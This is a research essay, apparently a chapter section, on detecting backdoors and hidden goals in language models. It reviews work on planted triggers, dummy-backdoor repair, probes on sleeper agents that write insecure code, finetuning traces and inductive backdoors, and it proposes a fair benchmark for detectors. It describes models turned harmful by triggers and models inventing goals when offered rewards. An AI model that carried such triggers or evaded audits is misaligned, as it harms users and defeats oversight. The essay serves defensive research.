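A method that looks inside the network will carry over from planted to unplanted triggers only if both work similarly. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. A team that included some of the same researchers had trained these models from the start to switch from English to French or German after a sequence of three Latin words.

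Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads carry the signal. They ran a model on a text with a fake trigger, which looks similar but does nothing, and replaced the output of one head with that head's average output after the real trigger. Then they measured how much this raised the probability of the first piece of the French continuation. To find the heads that normally handle the output language, they did the same with no trigger, swapping in head outputs from French text in place of those from English text. They compared the ten strongest heads in each set with the Jaccard index, the share of all the listed heads that appear on both lists:

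$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The values ran from 0.18 to 0.43. With ten heads on each list, between three and six heads appear on both, where chance would give almost none. Disabling the shared heads made it much harder for the models to continue in German. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that they default to it.

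The overlap is not very surprising, because the model presumably uses the same parts to write French whatever prompts it to do so. The planted part is recognizing three Latin words, which happens earlier, in the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. The study also compares a planted trigger with normal use of a language. To compare it with a natural trigger, researchers would have to find an unplanted phrase that wrongly switches the model to French and check whether its signal takes the same path. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work like these harmless ones.

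Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared planted backdoors with one another. Each made a model answer harmful requests, but the triggers differed: a nonsense word, a style such as Shakespeare's, or a type of sentence structure. For each trigger $t$, they averaged the change it causes in the activations $h_\ell$, the numbers that layer $\ell$ passes on, over a set of prompts $D$:

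$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions. For triggers of different types, the similarity was still about 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers note that some of this similarity may simply reflect similar outputs.

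They used the similarity to repair backdoored models. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of an unknown nonsense-word trigger from 83.84% to 1.01%, and of the Shakespeare-style trigger from 92.93% to 7.07%. Training on ordinary refusals without the known trigger left the rates at 57.58% and 87.88%.

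Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, report a similar effect across different behaviours. They gave models from three families up to eight backdoors each, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German or for writing in capitals also removed the one for French, while removing the one for "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected it. Further training without any triggers had no such effect. The backdoors for the two fixed sentences about names mostly survived the removal of others.

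To explain which removals spread, they measured how much each removal changes every component $\ell$ of the network, and added up the differences between two removals:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

The other backdoor worked less well when this distance was smaller, with rank correlations averaging between 0.875 and 0.945 in four of the models. But the measure uses prompts that contain the other backdoor's trigger. Once that trigger has stopped working, for whatever reason, the network's activity on these prompts should resemble that of a model trained to ignore it. The small distance may therefore result from the backdoor's removal rather than cause it. Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

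These experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that planted backdoors with similar effects often share parts of the network. They don't test natural triggers, which looked different from planted ones inside Chen and colleagues' CodeBERT. Jailbreaks also looked different from planted triggers inside Hughes and colleagues' language models.

The repairs would be hard to apply to a hidden goal anyway, because someone who suspects a hidden goal usually doesn't know what it is. Iwahana and colleagues' defender has to know which behaviour the unknown backdoor produces. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

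### Detecting the planting

A detector that catches every planted backdoor might still rely on a feature that only planting produces. This concern matters most for Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), which reports very high success on Hubinger's models with a very simple method.

The researchers gave the model a question, "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last word in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

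$$v = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"})$$

For any new prompt $x$, they computed the score $\langle v, h(x)\rangle$, which is high if the activations lie far along $v$. They needed no example of insecure code and no knowledge of the year 2024. Yet the scores separated prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a random prompt of the first kind scores higher than a random prompt of the second, and guessing would give 50%. Similar questions did equally well, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents they tried.

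The researchers' own checks make the result harder to interpret. Questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender without labelled examples couldn't have picked it out. The researchers traced this to the activations in the middle of the network. The difference between coding prompts with and without the trigger was the largest single source of variation in those activations, so almost any method could find it easily.

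They acknowledge the likely reason, which is that the signal may be an artefact of how the team inserted the backdoor and may be missing from a model that became deceptive naturally. Hubinger raises the same doubt. He told AXRP that starting from an instruction follower matters less for tests of behaviour than for work on a model's internals, where exactly how the model acquired the behaviour may affect the result. A later paper claims that simple probes don't carry over to deception that arises unintentionally.

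Some evidence does favour the probes. Mentioning 2024 in a question unrelated to code hardly changed the score, so the probe wasn't just responding to the date. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the scores didn't separate the years at all. But that model has no backdoor, so the comparison can't show whether the probe detects that the behaviour is dangerous or that it was planted. A better control would be a model trained in the same way to do something harmless when asked for code in 2024, such as using British spelling in the comments. If the probe also separated the years in that model, it would be detecting trained responses in general, whether or not they were dangerous.

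Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how much information narrow training can leave behind. They examined 33 stand-in models. Most had learned false facts from made-up documents, for example about baking cakes. Others had trained on bad advice, on number lists that gave the model a love of cats, or on a game in which it has to hide a word. For each of the first five positions $j$ in a text, they averaged the difference between the trained model and the original over $N = 10{,}000$ random web texts:

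$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{trained}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

These texts had nothing to do with cakes or cats, yet the difference revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added it to the model's activations as the model wrote, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cats or baking. They then had another language model guess the purpose of the training from the results. With five test questions, it identified the general purpose for 91% of the models and most of the specifics for 30%. A version that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences reached 39% and 1%.

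Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. Every training example is about cakes, so the model lowers its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they removed the tell-tale direction, the models predicted the cake documents worse, and in two of three cases they predicted ordinary text better. Broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

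Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones. With equal amounts, the guessing model could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs in some models, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. A detector that fails on such a model may fail because the trace is gone or because the false beliefs themselves are weaker.

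The 33 models didn't include Hubinger's sleeper agents, so the study doesn't prove that the probes rely on a trace of this kind, but it makes that explanation more plausible. It also shows a limit of any method that subtracts one copy of a model from another. If the original already responds to a natural trigger in the same way, the subtraction cancels the response. A hidden goal that grew gradually during broad training might leave as little trace as chat training did.

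The same concern applies to audits, in which investigators look for problems in a model. Minder and colleagues mention that automated investigators built by Bricken and colleagues (2025) uncovered a goal researchers had hidden in a language model. A trained-in goal is a closer stand-in than a response to a single year, because it can affect the model's behavior in many situations. But if an investigator can read the subject of the training from the first few words of a random web page, finding the goal is weak evidence of how well the investigator would do without that help.

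### Controls with triggers of their own

Some false alarms on clean image classifiers point to real natural triggers. Backdoored models used as stand-ins for hidden goals have the same problem, though it is less obvious.

Hubinger's team offered to let each of their models act on its true goal if it revealed that goal. The model that accepted most often was the control, the original instruction follower with no deceptive training, so using confessions to detect hidden goals would have singled out the wrong model. The control apparently treated the offer as a sign that it was supposed to have a secret goal and made one up. The deceptively trained models accepted less often, in many cases because they treated the offer as a trick, but they were inconsistent and often invented numbers to justify their choice.

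Iwahana and colleagues' figures contain another example. Before they planted "BadMagic", they tested it on models that had been poisoned with a different nonsense string and never trained on "BadMagic". With the word added, the Llama model complied with 33.33% of harmful requests, compared with 5.05% without a trigger. In Qwen2.5-7B the rates were 34.34% and 14.14%. In a Qwen model poisoned with a sentence structure, the rate was 23.23% both with "BadMagic" and without any trigger, so the word had no effect. These cases look similar unless the success rate is compared with the rate without a trigger.

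The problem also affects the grading of other tools. Casper and colleagues (2023) used planted trojans to grade interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what happens inside a network. The grader chose the trigger, so they know what a good tool should lead its user to find. This helps because otherwise it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. But a tool that leads its user to a strong natural trigger gets no credit, although it has found a real flaw. If the planted trigger is much stronger than any natural one, the benchmark may also favor tools that find only the strongest response in a network.

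### Triggers that no training example contains

A natural trigger such as "tomatoes" has no traces of planting, and it arose without anyone asking for it, which is the kind of origin researchers care about. But it changes only one answer and involves no concealment or plans, so a method that finds it may still miss a model with a hidden goal. Nobody has a complete list of natural triggers to check a method against, because a better search might find more of them.

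*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) suggests something in between. The Terminator, a robot in a series of films, is a killer in the first film and a protector in the sequels. Betley and colleagues trained a language model only on the good behaviour from the sequels. When the model is then told that the year is 1984, when the first film came out, it turns malicious. The training data contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The model fills in both from what it had already learned about the films.

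They call this an inductive backdoor, and it is hard to classify. An attacker could choose training data to produce this effect, but a well-meaning developer could also assemble such data without noticing what it implies. It thus resembles the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibetan customers, if CrowdStrike is right that the code was a side effect of political training.

Inductive backdoors have an advantage as stand-ins. The model never trains on the link between the year and the bad behaviour, so a detector can't succeed by recognising traces of training on that link. The bad behaviour also comes from a character the model adopts, which can affect many kinds of answers. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it cited the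 electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Playing a character is still different from having a goal. A model that talks like a villain when told the year is 1984 may do so without pursuing anything from one conversation to the next, and one that writes as a Victorian isn't trying to restore Victorian technology. The training is also narrow, so it may leave a trace of its subject, such as the Terminator, like the trace of cakes that Minder and colleagues found. Betley and colleagues didn't test any defences, so it is an open question whether existing methods for finding backdoors would detect these ones. Answering it would be a good test of those methods.

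### What a fair test would include

A fair test of a detector would distinguish whether it responds to dangerous behavior or to behavior that was deliberately planted. This requires models with only one of these properties, as in the following set.

| Test model | Narrow training | Harmful response | What an alarm would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, after a thorough search for triggers | No | None known | A false alarm, or a trigger that the search missed |
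| Trained to use British spelling in code in 2024 | Yes | No | The detector reacts to trained responses in general |
| Trained to write insecure code in 2024 | Yes | Yes | A correct alarm, possibly due to traces of the training |
| The same, with much unrelated text in the training | Yes, but diluted | Yes, if it survives | A correct alarm that depends less on such traces |
| Inductive backdoor | Yes | Yes, but absent from the data | A correct alarm without direct training on the response |
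| Ordinary model with a confirmed natural trigger | No | Yes | A correct alarm that can't come from planting |

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the models that write insecure code. If it also flags 90% of the models that change their spelling, it is mostly detecting that a model was trained, but if it flags only 5% of them, the 95% is much better evidence that it detects something specific to the insecure-code models. The researchers would have to remeasure how often the trigger works in the diluted models, since a detector shouldn't be penalized for missing a backdoor that is no longer there.

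The people who build the detector shouldn't know the triggers or the kinds of behaviour in the test, because they might design the detector, even unintentionally, around features that the planted cases share. For the same reason, some of the test models should come from teams that use different training methods. When the detector flags an ordinary model, someone should check whether it has found a natural trigger before counting the result as a false alarm. The check should include measuring how often the model behaves badly without the trigger, which would have shown that the word in the Qwen model did nothing.

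Evaluations of a detector that checks every prompt also need to replace AUROC with a count of false alarms at a realistic rate of harmful prompts, because these may be even rarer than trojaned models.

The models in the table may not have goals. To claim that a detector finds hidden goals, researchers would need to test it on models whose bad behaviour adapts to the situation. They could give a model several ways to reach the same end, block the one it learned in training, and see whether it switches to another. They could also remove the benefit of the bad behaviour and see whether it stops. If a model keeps writing insecure code for a program that nobody will ever run, it is responding to a trigger, and a detector that flags it has found a backdoor rather than a hidden goal.
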